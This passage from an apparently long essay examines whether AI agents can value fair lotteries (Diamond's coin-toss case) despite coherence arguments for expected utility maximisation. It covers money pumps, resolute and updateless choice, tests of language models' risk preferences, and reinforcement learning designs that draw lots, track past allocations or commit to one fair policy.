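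Suppose this holds, and both observers satisfy independence. Observer 1 ranks X = (2, 9) at least as high as Y = (5, 5), with Ana's expected utility first. We can show that Observer 2 must do so too:

1. Mix each option with Z = (0, 100), giving Z a probability of 0.9. The results are (0.2, 90.9) for X and (0.5, 90.5) for Y.
2. By independence, Observer 1 still ranks the mixture with X at least as high.
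3. That mixture is more unequal than the other, so Observer 2 must accept it as well.
4. By independence again, Observer 2 ranks X at least as high as Y.

If X had favoured Ana, we would have mixed both options with one that put her far ahead of Ben. The same argument applies to every pair of options on which Ana and Ben disagree, and Pareto determines the ranking of the other pairs. The two observers therefore rank all options the same way.

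A utilitarian meets all of these conditions, so no other agent that meets them can be more inequality averse. An agent could give Ana twice Ben's weight, but that would favour her whether she is ahead or behind. The result requires that either person could be better off than the other. If Ana were always worse off, giving her more weight would make an agent more averse to inequality.

Bommier and Zuber also prove a version for choices over several periods that assumes dynamic consistency and separability instead of independence. If one observer is at least as inequality averse as the other, the two must agree about everything after the first period. This version requires some state of the world to matter so little that outcomes in the other states can determine who is better off.

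The explanation for the result starts with a population of identical people who each face a private choice about a risk. Because each choice affects only the person making it, a planner who respects Pareto has to let them all choose as they wish. The planner must accept their choices whether they take one shared gamble, which would leave them equal, or separate gambles, which could leave them very unequal. The proof fails if the planner may take unrealised possibilities into account. An agent that wants to keep Pareto and dynamic consistency and still be more averse to inequality than a utilitarian therefore has to give up separability.

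### Where should a resolute agent start counting?

Gustafsson considers a resolute version of ex ante prioritarianism that gives up separability. The agent ranks plans by people's expectations at one privileged point in the decision tree, then sticks to the best one. If that point is just before the coin toss, the agent chooses inequality whichever way the coin lands and gives each person an expected 103, which solves the original problem.

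But it is unclear which point the agent should measure the chances from. The first point in a decision tree depends on how much of the past someone chose to draw, and starting earlier can change what the agent does. Suppose again that there are two organisers, and that the other one would have given the place to Ben if an earlier coin had landed tails. It landed heads, so our agent decides. If the agent measures from now, Ana's and Ben's chances are (1, 0) if it gives Ana the place, so it prefers to toss a coin. If it measures from before the earlier toss, their chances are (½, ½) if it gives Ana the place and (¼, ¾) if it tosses again, so it gives her the place.

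One suggestion is to count from the first choice the agent ever faced. This fails when different agents choose at different steps. In Gustafsson's case, suppose Ana would choose if the coin landed heads and Ben if it landed tails, and neither had faced a choice before. Each would count from a point after the toss and choose (100, 100). Together they would carry out the plan that gives both of them a worse prospect, even though both are resolute.

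All agents could calculate people's expected wellbeing from the same point, the beginning of time. But many people might never have existed, and someone who never exists probably has no level of wellbeing. If so, these people had no expected wellbeing at that point. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey have suggested treating non-existence as zero, or using each person's expectation on the condition that they exist. Someone with a 50% chance of existing, and a wellbeing level of 100 if they do, has an expectation of 50 on the first suggestion and 100 on the second, so a prioritarian would give them much more priority on the first.

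Gustafsson has another objection that applies wherever the agent starts. After the coin lands heads, the resolute agent chooses (142, 64) over (100, 100). It gives Ana an extra 42 when it could have given Ben an extra 36, so a prioritarian agent knowingly favours the person who will be much better off. Gustafsson finds it strange to justify this by what people could expect before the toss, when everyone now knows how the coin landed.

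He says these past expectations matter at the start, when they are people's actual prospects, and that an agent can see then that its rule will make everyone's prospects worse. His own argument relies on them only at that point, so it doesn't imply that they still matter after the toss.

This objection is more damaging to prioritarians than to people who value fair draws for Broome's reasons. For Broome, the loser's past chance is part of how the agent treated people with equal claims, so the mother can point to the chance her son had. Broome's theory also doesn't require an agent to choose inequality in Gustafsson's case. Equal outcomes of 100 are fairer than a gamble between 142 and 64, so the agent can choose equality at every point if it thinks the extra fairness is worth an expected loss of 3 per person.

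## Do coherence arguments show that an AI agent must give up ex ante fairness?

An agent that values fair draws can end up worse off by its own standards if, after each toss, it evaluates its options without regard to earlier tosses. If coherence arguments are right, developers can prevent such losses only by making the agent an expected utility maximiser. If we describe outcomes only by who gets what, Diamond's agent would then have to give up its preference for the coin toss.

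### From self-improving machines to dominated strategies

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought the argument into AI safety. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he explained that self-improvement tends to remove irrationalities and vulnerabilities, meaning places where a system risks loss or death. He expected this whether the system began as a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.

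Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, developed the idea in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100 people. If he spends efficiently, there is a price per life below which he takes options and above which he rejects them, apart from options too large for his remaining budget. If no single price fits his choices, he could save more people by moving money from some options to others. If he cares more about children than about the elderly, the same reasoning gives him a consistent exchange rate between the two.

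Yudkowsky's argument for independence uses a switch. Someone with Allais preferences pays a penny to change the switch before a coin toss, then pays another penny afterwards to change it back. A similar setup can make an agent pay twice if it applies the square-root rule afresh at each step. Suppose Ana and Ben toss a coin for the last place on the course. Ben gets the place if he wins, but if Ana wins, the outcome depends on a switch. In the first position she gets the place, and in the second another toss decides between them. The switch starts in the second position.

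| When the agent chooses | Second toss if Ana wins | Ana keeps the place if she wins | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 1.37 | 1.41 | Pays a penny to cancel the second toss |
| After Ana wins | 1.41 | 1 | Pays a penny to restore it |

If Ana wins, the agent has paid two pennies to leave the switch where it started.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, set out the general argument as two premises and a conclusion:

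1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as an expected utility maximiser.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. We will therefore be able to represent such agents as expected utility maximisers.

A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

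### What the theorems establish

Thornley argues that the first premise is false. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey connect axioms with utility functions but don't concern dominated strategies. Writers also cite results such as Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments, but these constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

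Thornley also found gaps in Omohundro's derivation, which leaves out completeness and continuity. Omohundro described part of it as a simpler version of a 1987 argument by Green. But Green assumed every axiom except independence, and claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

One critic replied that these are obviously theorems about coherence. Thornley answered that the first premise would be false even if we called them coherence theorems. He seems right, because the argument needs a link between violating the axioms and suffering a loss, and the theorems on his list don't establish one.

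Money pumps could supply the link, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose in a series of decisions. Thornley resists them mainly by denying that an advanced agent's preferences must be complete. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. This person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps, and they can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they turned down earlier. Thornley proves that an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences can follow this rule without ever acting against a strict preference.

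Thornley's objection doesn't protect a fair agent from Gustafsson's money pump for independence, because the pump assumes complete preferences and the fair agent already has them. Whether this agent must give up ex ante fairness therefore depends on whether it must satisfy independence. In the switch example, an agent that judges afresh after Ana wins strictly prefers another toss, and can avoid the second payment only by acting against that preference.

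### Efficient choices with shifting weights

A single choice gives us no money pump, but we can still ask whether a fair agent wastes anything people could have had. Suppose the agent can choose any pair of expected utilities for Ana and Ben from a set that is convex because the agent can randomise freely. It picks the pair that maximises W, an increasing and concave function of the two.

1. The choice is efficient. If another available pair were better for one person and no worse for the other, W would be higher there.
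2. The pairs that W ranks above the chosen one also form a convex set, and none of them is available.
3. We can draw a straight line between two convex sets that don't overlap. The chosen pair lies on this line, and all the other available pairs lie on the line or on the near side of it.
4. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights. With those weights, no available pair has a higher weighted sum than the chosen one.

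When W is smooth, each person's weight is the rate at which W rises with that person's utility. If W = u₁u₂, Ana's weight is u₂ and Ben's is u₁.

Suppose two courses each have one place left. The first is worth 1 to either Ana or Ben, and the second is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben.

| | Limit on expected utilities | Agent's choice | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First course | u₁ + u₂ = 1 | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
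| Second course | u₁ + 2u₂ = 2 | (1, ½) | (1, 2) |

The agent tosses a fair coin both times, but no fixed weights fit both choices. With equal weights, giving Ana the place outright in the second choice would score 2 and the toss only 1.5. With a weight of 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, giving Ben the place outright in the first choice would score 2 and the toss again 1.5. An observer would have to see both choices to tell the agent apart from a weighted utilitarian who is indifferent between the toss and the alternatives.

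The complete class theorem has the same geometry, with possible states of the world in place of people and probabilities in place of weights. It states that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states. Yudkowsky calls this theorem the "real argument" for expected utility, but it applies to one decision problem at a time, so the probabilities can differ between problems. In the version with people, the product rule meets the corresponding condition in each problem, with weights that change between problems. Its choice in any single problem is therefore undominated, even though the rule violates independence.

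The weights depend on the agent being able to randomise freely. Suppose the only draw available for the first course has a 10% chance of wasting the place. The agent's options are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), and it picks the draw. No positive weights give the draw the highest score, because it scores 0.45 times their sum, while giving the place to the person with the larger weight scores at least half their sum. The draw still isn't dominated in terms of Ana's and Ben's prospects, because either alternative would leave one of them with no chance.

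A more serious problem arises when the agent makes several choices separately. If it tosses a coin for each of the two courses, Ana expects a total utility of 1.5 and Ben expects 1. If it instead gives Ben the first place and Ana the second, Ana gets 2 and Ben still gets 1, so tossing separately was a mistake. Robert would make the same mistake if he used different exchange rates for different parts of his budget. The agent can avoid it by applying the product rule to the totals, assuming that people's utilities from the two courses add up. The second plan then scores 2 and the separate tosses score 1.5. A utilitarian with fixed weights could decide about each course separately, but a fair agent has to consider them together, which gets harder as it makes more decisions.

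### Why the couple refuse to pay a penny

When choices come in sequence, Hammond's theorem implies that a fair agent must either abandon its best plan or let possibilities that are no longer open affect what it does. Garrabrant's married couple let them. The couple would normally choose Boston, but because they have an 80% chance of moving to California, they choose Atlanta as their fallback. Suppose the California job offer doesn't come, and someone offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. A couple who ignored the lost chance of California would pay the penny and undo their own plan.

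Garrabrant says his couple refuse because they still count the husband's lost chance of California, and so are content with Atlanta. This makes them "updateless", meaning that they choose a policy for every contingency and keep caring about a possibility after learning that it didn't happen. Garrabrant also imagines that they never discussed a fallback because they already had the job, which then disappeared overnight. They can still work out which plan they would have made and follow it.

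The shifting weights explain why this works. Under the plan, the wife expects 0.3 and the husband 0.82, so the product rule gives her a weight of 0.82 and him a weight of 0.3. With those weights, Atlanta is worth 0.44 and Boston 0.31, so a weighted utilitarian would also refuse to pay the penny. If an updateless fair agent can randomise freely, its whole plan maximises some weighted sum of utilities, and each later step maximises the same sum. Within the plan, it therefore behaves like an expected utility maximiser, except that it cares which of several tied options it takes. If the chance of California had been different, it might have started with different weights.

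One of several objections from readers of Garrabrant's proposal was that the couple's utility could depend on whether the job offer came, so that Atlanta is better than Boston if no offer came. The couple would then satisfy independence. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies a similar idea to the Allais choices, which satisfy independence once utility can also depend on what a person would have received under the other option.

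But the suggestion fails if the probability of the job offer changes. With the same illustrative numbers, and only the two cities as fallbacks, the couple plan to move to Atlanta only if the chance of California is above 20%. At 10% they would choose Boston. No offer came in either case, so that fact can't explain the difference. The utility function would also have to record the earlier probability, which brings back the problems with outcomes that record exact chances.

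Another critic said that both spouses would do better with insurance, in which the husband compensates his wife if they have to move. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximise the sum of their utilities if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate. The limit on what they can achieve then always has the same slope, so the weights never shift. But he assumes that the decision is too large for the husband to compensate her efficiently.

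Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, had earlier described two AI systems that might want to build an agent of this kind. One wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and the other wants the same for staples. If they merged into an agent that maximised the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the other system would refuse to merge. Both might accept an agent that strictly preferred an even chance of each goal to either goal for certain, but that agent would violate independence. One reply is that the two systems could toss a trusted coin first and then build an expected utility maximiser for the winner's goal. Each would get a fair chance without building an agent that violates independence, provided they can toss the coin before they merge.

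### Does resolute choice answer the argument?

In the forum post *On The Independence Axiom*, Ihor makes a general case for agents like Garrabrant's couple. He points out that, by Hammond's theorem, an agent can violate independence and still avoid the money pump if it keeps to its plans and gives up separability. He also quotes Garrabrant's complaint that arguments for utility assume "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently".

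Thornley replied with a dilemma that he credits to Gustafsson. If a resolute agent prefers something else when the time comes to carry out its plan, acting against that preference seems irrational. If it has instead changed its preferences to fit the plan, we haven't defended the original ones. Ihor answered that the agent's preferences had always been about the whole course of events, so they never changed.

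A fair agent seems able to give this answer. If the mother in Machina's example follows Epstein and Segal's rule, she prefers to refuse her son a second toss and acts on that preference. She would still have to say when the procedure began, the difficulty Gustafsson raised for resolute prioritarians.

Thornley also pointed out that sophisticated agents are vulnerable to money pumps, because they can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Ihor had claimed they were immune, and amended the post. A fair agent that would pay to prevent later offers of a toss has this problem.

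Another commenter suggested that updateless agents may still satisfy independence when they choose between policies. Some do, but Diamond's agent strictly prefers a random choice between "give Ana the place" and "give Ben the place" to either policy, so it violates independence over policies too.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether AI agents that satisfy independence would gain more resources in a free market than agents that don't. One commenter replied that it depends on the measure, because agents that maximise expected resources will do well on expected resources. An agent that spends resources on fair draws will have less left for other things, even if nobody can money-pump it. Competition could therefore select against fairness, as it could against any value that takes resources to act on, including one that an expected utility maximiser holds.

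### Are people's chances among the agent's ends?

We can judge whether an agent loses by its own standards only if we know what it wants. Thoma uses this point to set up a dilemma in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*. Either an agent's attitudes to lotteries are among its ends, or only its attitudes to outcomes are.

If attitudes to lotteries count, what the agent should do depends on which lotteries are relevant. If they are the ones still open, the agent should choose what it now prefers, and it does nothing wrong by dropping an earlier plan. If they are the ones it faced at the start, it should keep to the plan even if it now prefers something else. Hammond's argument requires the agent to satisfy both demands, but Thoma finds no single standard that supports both.

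If only outcomes count, an agent that pays to bind its later choices gets a worse outcome, whatever happens, than if it had followed the same plan without paying. Thoma accepts that this is irrational. But if only outcomes count, the agent doesn't have to follow its preferences between lotteries at each step. It can therefore carry out the plan without paying and without adopting independence.

This second defence works for people with Allais preferences, but not for Diamond's agent. Thoma thinks that if only outcomes count, rationality still requires state-by-state dominance. An agent that gives up a little to have a fair toss violates this requirement because, however the coin lands, it gets an outcome it ranks below giving Ana the place outright. In Thoma's example, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and could add a little extra if the friend on the left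 wins, without giving anything up. They might decline because the extra candy would make the friends' prospects less equal. We can defend that choice only if equal prospects are among the person's ends.

A fair agent therefore has to rely on the first half of the dilemma. Thoma worries that we then can't defend even basic principles of choice. That worry is serious for a theory of rationality that applies to every agent, but it is less of a problem for an agent whose designer has specified a welfare function, because the function determines how the agent ranks every lottery.

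Yudkowsky discusses a similar case in which someone takes the certain $1 million because they value the feeling of certainty. He concedes that valuing feelings about probabilities "genuinely does not fit" expected utility theory, but asks whether a minute of that feeling is worth giving up a likely $5 million. Similarly, if a fair draw has a 10% chance of wasting the place, the agent's designer has to decide whether fairness is worth that risk, and avoiding dominated strategies doesn't determine the answer.

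### Would training remove the preference?

Even if a fair agent can be exploited, AI developers may not remove every such weakness. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects three claims behind the coherence argument: that a money pump supports each axiom, that advanced AI will be immune to money pumps, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour. The third fails because any behaviour fits some utility function. His objection to the first is about continuity, and it doesn't help a fair agent because he thinks there is a money pump for independence.

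Bales's doubts about the second claim are more useful here. An agent with exploitable preferences loses nothing until somebody exploits them. In the switch example, that person would have to know the agent's rule, control the switch and have a reason to collect the pennies. People who exploit others usually rely on fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against these. Bales also observes that companies face intense competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences.

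Removing exploitable preferences also has drawbacks. It takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, and exact expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Removing these preferences may be bad from the AI's own point of view too. Bales imagines a system with cyclic preferences that trains its successor. If the successor's preferences are transitive, it will sometimes pay to swap one thing for another that the original system considers worse. By similar reasoning, a system that values fair draws would have a reason to pass that value on to its successor.

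Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations where exploitation is likely. Training that penalises a fair agent for repeated tosses could produce an agent that no longer cares about people's chances, or one that holds a single toss and honours the result. Both would avoid the losses, so we can't predict from coherence arguments alone which one we would get.

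### How language models choose between lotteries

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, examines whether language models' preferences have the expected utility property, as part of a wider study of the models' values. It concludes that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems".

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied these axioms more often than those that didn't. With reasoning switched on, the small open model Qwen3-4B almost always chose a gamble over a sure payment when the gamble's expected value was higher, and the sure payment when it was lower. It also weighted probabilities almost linearly, as expected utility theory requires. But it strongly preferred a bet with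 known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds, and when the prompt told it to show fear, it almost never gambled.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a poorer fit for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, another small open model. The model's preferences over gambles with three possible outcomes resembled neither the predictions of expected utility theory nor those of cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose. Both language models are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what those systems would do.

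In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), most models had almost complete preferences, and their choices respected stochastic dominance. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option to a menu doesn't change how an agent compares the others. This condition differs from the independence axiom despite the similar name, so the failure isn't evidence that models care about fair chances.

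It can also be hard to tell which axiom a model has violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the Allais choices may come from a violation of independence or, on the philosopher Isaac Levi's analysis, from incomplete preferences. A simple test of Diamond's case would be ambiguous in the same way, because a model that chose the coin toss might strictly prefer it, be indifferent, or have no settled preference.

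We also can't answer Diamond's question from a model's views about fair outcomes. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses criteria such as the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, whether anyone envies anyone else, and how well the worst-off person does. When Ana and Ben want a single place, the gap and the worst-off person's outcome are the same whoever gets it, whether or not a coin toss decided.

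A better test would ask the model to choose between giving the place to Ana, giving it to Ben, and holding a draw with a 5% chance that neither gets it. The researchers should tell the model that nobody will learn how it chose. If it reliably picked the draw, that would be evidence of a strict preference for fair chances. The researchers could then tell it that Ana had won and offer a second draw, to see whether it keeps the first result. They would also need to vary the order of the options, because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models often favour one position when two options are identical.

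## Which fairness-sensitive agents can a designer build?

A designer who wants an AI agent to distribute things fairly has at least four options. The agent can maximise expected utility with a utility function that penalises unequal results. It can add up people's utilities and draw lots whenever its best options tie. It can record what people have received, or how recipients were chosen, and use that record in later decisions. Or it can pick one policy that maximises a concave function of people's expected utilities and keep to it. These agents behave differently in Diamond's case, and the differences are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents.

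### The last place as a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its policy to increase its total reward, called the return. Suppose an agent has two actions, with payoffs to Ana and Ben of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and takes the first with probability p.

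If the designer assigns fixed rewards r and s to the two actions, and the agent takes the first with probability p, the expected reward is pr + (1 − p)s. This is linear in p, so it is highest when the agent always takes the action with the larger reward, unless r equals s, in which case every policy has the same expected reward. No reward of this kind makes an even draw between the actions better than every other policy.

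The designer could instead keep a separate return for each person and multiply the two.

| Policy | Expected returns | Product of expected returns | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose Ana | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Choose Ana with probability ¾ | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.19 | 0 |
| Choose Ana with probability ½ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

The product of expected returns is p(1 − p), which is highest at even odds. The expected product is zero for every policy because one person always gets nothing.

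With two rounds, the agent can give the place to Ana in one and to Ben in the other. Each then gets a return of 1, so the product of their expected returns and the expected product of their returns both equal 1. Tossing a coin in each round also gives each person an expected return of 1, but half the time one person gets both places, so the expected product is only ½. An agent that can remember whose turn it is therefore doesn't need the coin.

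An equal split of an odd number of rounds leaves one place over. With three rounds, drawing lots for the extra place raises the product of expected returns from 2 to 2.25, a gain of 12.5%. With 101 rounds, the gain is about 0.01%, so lotteries matter most for things people receive once, such as an organ.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls a policy "fairness-optimal" if it maximises the product of expected utilities. It applies this to a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The solution is to choose each event with equal probability, which the overview interprets as spending half their time at each. That interpretation fits a choice repeated over many evenings, but on any single evening one of them still goes to the event they like less.

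### Averaging before or after

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains the reinforcement learning terms for the ex ante and ex post orders of calculation. The ex ante order, "scalarised expected returns", averages each person's return across runs and then applies the welfare function, while the ex post order, "expected scalarised returns", applies the function to each complete run and then averages the results.

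Mertens and colleagues connect the choice of when to average to how often people face the result. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average speed and power use, so it can average first. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares how it turns out, so averaging should come last. By this reasoning, Diamond's case seems to call for averaging last, because there is only one place. A defender of fair chances would reply that the averages still matter here because they measure how the agent treats people.

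*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example where the better policy depends on whether returns are multiplied before or after taking expectations. One policy gives each of two objectives an expected 1.5 per step, and another gives each of them 1. The first policy has the larger product of expected returns. But in every run of it, one objective or the other gets nothing, so the expected product of its returns is zero, which is lower than the second policy's.

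Sometimes several timescales matter at once. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers who share three toxic tasks. Leaving aside random variation, the most skilled worker absorbs a dose of 17.5 from a day on the worst task, and the others would absorb 28 and 56. In the model, harm rises most steeply at around 25 in a day and 400 in a month. Only the most skilled worker can do the worst task without passing the daily level, but 30 days of it add up to 525. Someone who schedules by daily doses alone or monthly doses alone will therefore miss one of the dangers.

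According to *Fair Prophets* (2026), the order also matters for agents that have to allocate goods before they know what will come later. If the agent averages first, good and bad luck can cancel out across possible runs, but if it averages last, it has to keep the allocation balanced within each run and so must track its remaining budget. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) considers a stricter standard, under which every possible result must reach a given level of fairness. It proves that whenever a randomised method can guarantee a given level, some method without randomness can too.

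### What a single reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can understand every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history lists everything the agent observed and did. They prove that a reward based only on the latest step can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth axiom about time. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

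Taking turns violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the designer doesn't mind who goes first but wants Ana and Ben to get one place each. In the second round, choosing whoever missed out in the first must then earn more reward than choosing the same person again. A reward that ignores the first round can't do this. The designer can solve the problem by adding the first round's winner to the state, which is the information the agent acts on.

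Violations of independence are harder to repair. Bowling and colleagues show that they arise in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises one expected return while keeping another above a minimum. Fairness constraints can also cause them. Suppose Ana and Ben must each have an expected return of at least 0.4. Giving the place to either of them outright breaks this rule, but tossing a coin satisfies it. The agent therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

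*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that designers who express a goal as a reward accept such restrictions, often without noticing. An agent that values fair chances needs either a different objective or a state that records how it chose people.

### Penalising unequal results

The most conservative option is an expected utility maximiser that dislikes unequal results. It applies a concave welfare function to people's results in each possible outcome, then takes the expected value. In Diamond's case, it is therefore indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the good to either person outright, but it prefers a compromise if one is available.

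Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study a language model of this kind in *When to Ask a Question*. A user leaves some details out of a request, and the model can either guess them or ask questions, which take up the user's time. Suppose there are four yes-or-no details, and half of all users want yes to all four while the rest want no to all four. If the model asks nothing and always answers yes, it gets all four details right for half the users and none for the rest. If it answers yes to two and no to two, it gets two right for everyone. If each user's score is the square root of the number of details the model gets right, the first reply scores ½ × √4 + ½ × √0 = 1 on average, and the compromise scores √2 ≈ 1.41.

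Park and colleagues prove that such a model never needs to randomise its reply. A random reply's score is the average of the scores of the replies it might produce, so the best single reply does at least as well. An agent that averaged each user's outcomes before assessing fairness would be indifferent between the compromise and a coin toss between the two extreme replies, because both give each user two correct details on average.

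Inequality aversion can also make the model ask more questions. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as a loss of 0.3 of a correct guess. The best number of questions was four without inequality aversion. Strong inequality aversion raised it to ten, enough to learn every preference. In their theoretical model, however, the number eventually falls again as inequality aversion increases, because each question burdens everyone.

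This design keeps all the expected utility axioms but gives up ex ante Pareto.

### Adding up utilities and drawing lots on ties

A designer can keep both expected utility and ex ante Pareto by having the agent maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The designer then adds a rule that the agent must draw lots with equal odds whenever its best options tie. This rule affects only how the agent chooses among options it ranks equally, so the agent's ranking still satisfies independence.

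In Diamond's case this agent always tosses the coin, but it won't give up any expected benefit to do so. If the toss has a 1% chance of wasting the place, or if Ana would benefit 1% more than Ben, the agent gives the place away directly.

Exact ties are rare when an agent has learned its utilities from data. It might score Ana's claim at 0.731 and Ben's at 0.729 when the difference is only noise. The designer could treat scores within 0.05 of each other as tied, but such ties aren't transitive. An option worth 1.04 would tie with options worth 1.00 and 1.08, but those two wouldn't tie with each other.

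Many language models already have an objective close to a sum of utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify a reward that adds up users' utilities.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and this penalty makes the trained model randomise. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If choosing Ana and choosing Ben earn the same reward, their relative odds don't change, so a model that originally chose Ana nine times as often as Ben will still do so. To get a fair draw, the designer has to make the model call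 a random number generator.

The designer also has to limit the rule to one draw for each good. After Ana wins, the two options still tie, so without this limit the rule would require the agent to hold another toss if Ben asked for one, as the son did in Machina's example.

### Keeping a record of the past

An agent can also carry information about the past in its state. Its next choice can then depend on whether it records what people received or how the agent chose the recipients. Suppose there are two places to give out, one after the other, and Ana won the first in a coin toss. An agent that records allocations gives Ben the second place, because Ana already has one and he has none. If the agent records procedures instead, it tosses again, because both had a fair chance at the first place, and this may leave Ben with nothing.

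Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, study agents that record how much each person has received. If a person can receive up to 1 in each round, their total after 1,000 rounds can be anything up to 1,000, and the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of people's totals. Kumar and Yeoh propose multiplying the old total by a factor below 1 before each new round. With a factor of 0.9, the total never exceeds 10.

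Discounting also changes how the agent treats latecomers. Suppose Alice receives 1 in each of ten rounds before Bob arrives, and the agent always favours whoever has the lower total. Without discounting, it gives Bob everything for the next ten rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, Alice's recorded total is about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he catches up after five rounds. Kumar and Yeoh think full compensation could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob before he arrived. But discounting also means that real injustices have almost no effect on the agent's choices once they are old enough.

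An agent that records only allocations has no reason to toss a coin in Diamond's case, because nobody has received anything yet. If the record also covers procedures, the designer can add a third action, "toss the coin", and have the state record that a toss took place. With the earlier values of 1 for a place won in a toss and 0.8 for one given by favour, the third action is best. This avoids the earlier problem with single rewards because the procedure is now one of the agent's options. The reward must be able to depend on the toss, so it isn't enough for the agent to randomise internally between its two original actions, since the state would not show whether it used fair odds.

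This agent maximises expected utility and will give up some other benefit for a fair draw. But it depends on redescribing outcomes, which raises the difficulties discussed earlier. Rewarding an agent for tossing coins may also teach it to hold unnecessary draws.

### Choosing one plan and keeping to it

The last option is to calculate each person's expected utility under each complete policy, then apply a concave welfare function to those expected utilities. The agent picks the best policy and follows it without recalculating at each step. It strictly prefers the coin toss, and it gives up independence, state-by-state dominance and decision-tree separability.

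Designers can find such a policy by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. For the product of expected utilities, each round has three steps:

1. Work out each person's expected utility under the current policy.
2. Give each person a weight of 1 divided by their expected utility, so that people with worse prospects count for more.
3. Find the policy that maximises the weighted sum, mix a little of it into the current policy, and repeat.

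If Ana expects 0.8 and Ben expects 0.2, their weights are 1.25 and 5, so the next step moves some probability to Ben. At even odds their weights are equal, every policy ties, and the process can stop. The process can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, because the possible lists of expected utilities form a convex set and the logarithm of the product is concave. The agent has to store the mixed policy as well as the final weights, because under those weights a coin toss scores no higher than any other policy.

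*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies this idea to text. A language model represents each participant, and the participant's utility for a statement is the probability that their model would write it, which is only a rough measure of how much they would approve of it. Blair and Larson find the lottery over complete statements with the largest product of expected utilities, then convert it into a rule for choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The rule takes its probabilities at each step from the original lottery, so following it reproduces that lottery exactly.

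An example shows why the system shouldn't recalculate halfway. Suppose there are three possible statements:

- X is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben.
- Y is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben.
- Z is worth 0.4 to each of them.

The best lottery gives X and Y a probability of ½ each, for a product of 0.25. Suppose X and Z begin with the same word, and the system has just written it. It should go on to write X under the plan. If it instead maximised the product again using only the statements still available, it would choose Z with probability 5/6. Ana's expectation at the start would then be 0.25 and Ben's about 0.67, so the product would fall to 0.17.

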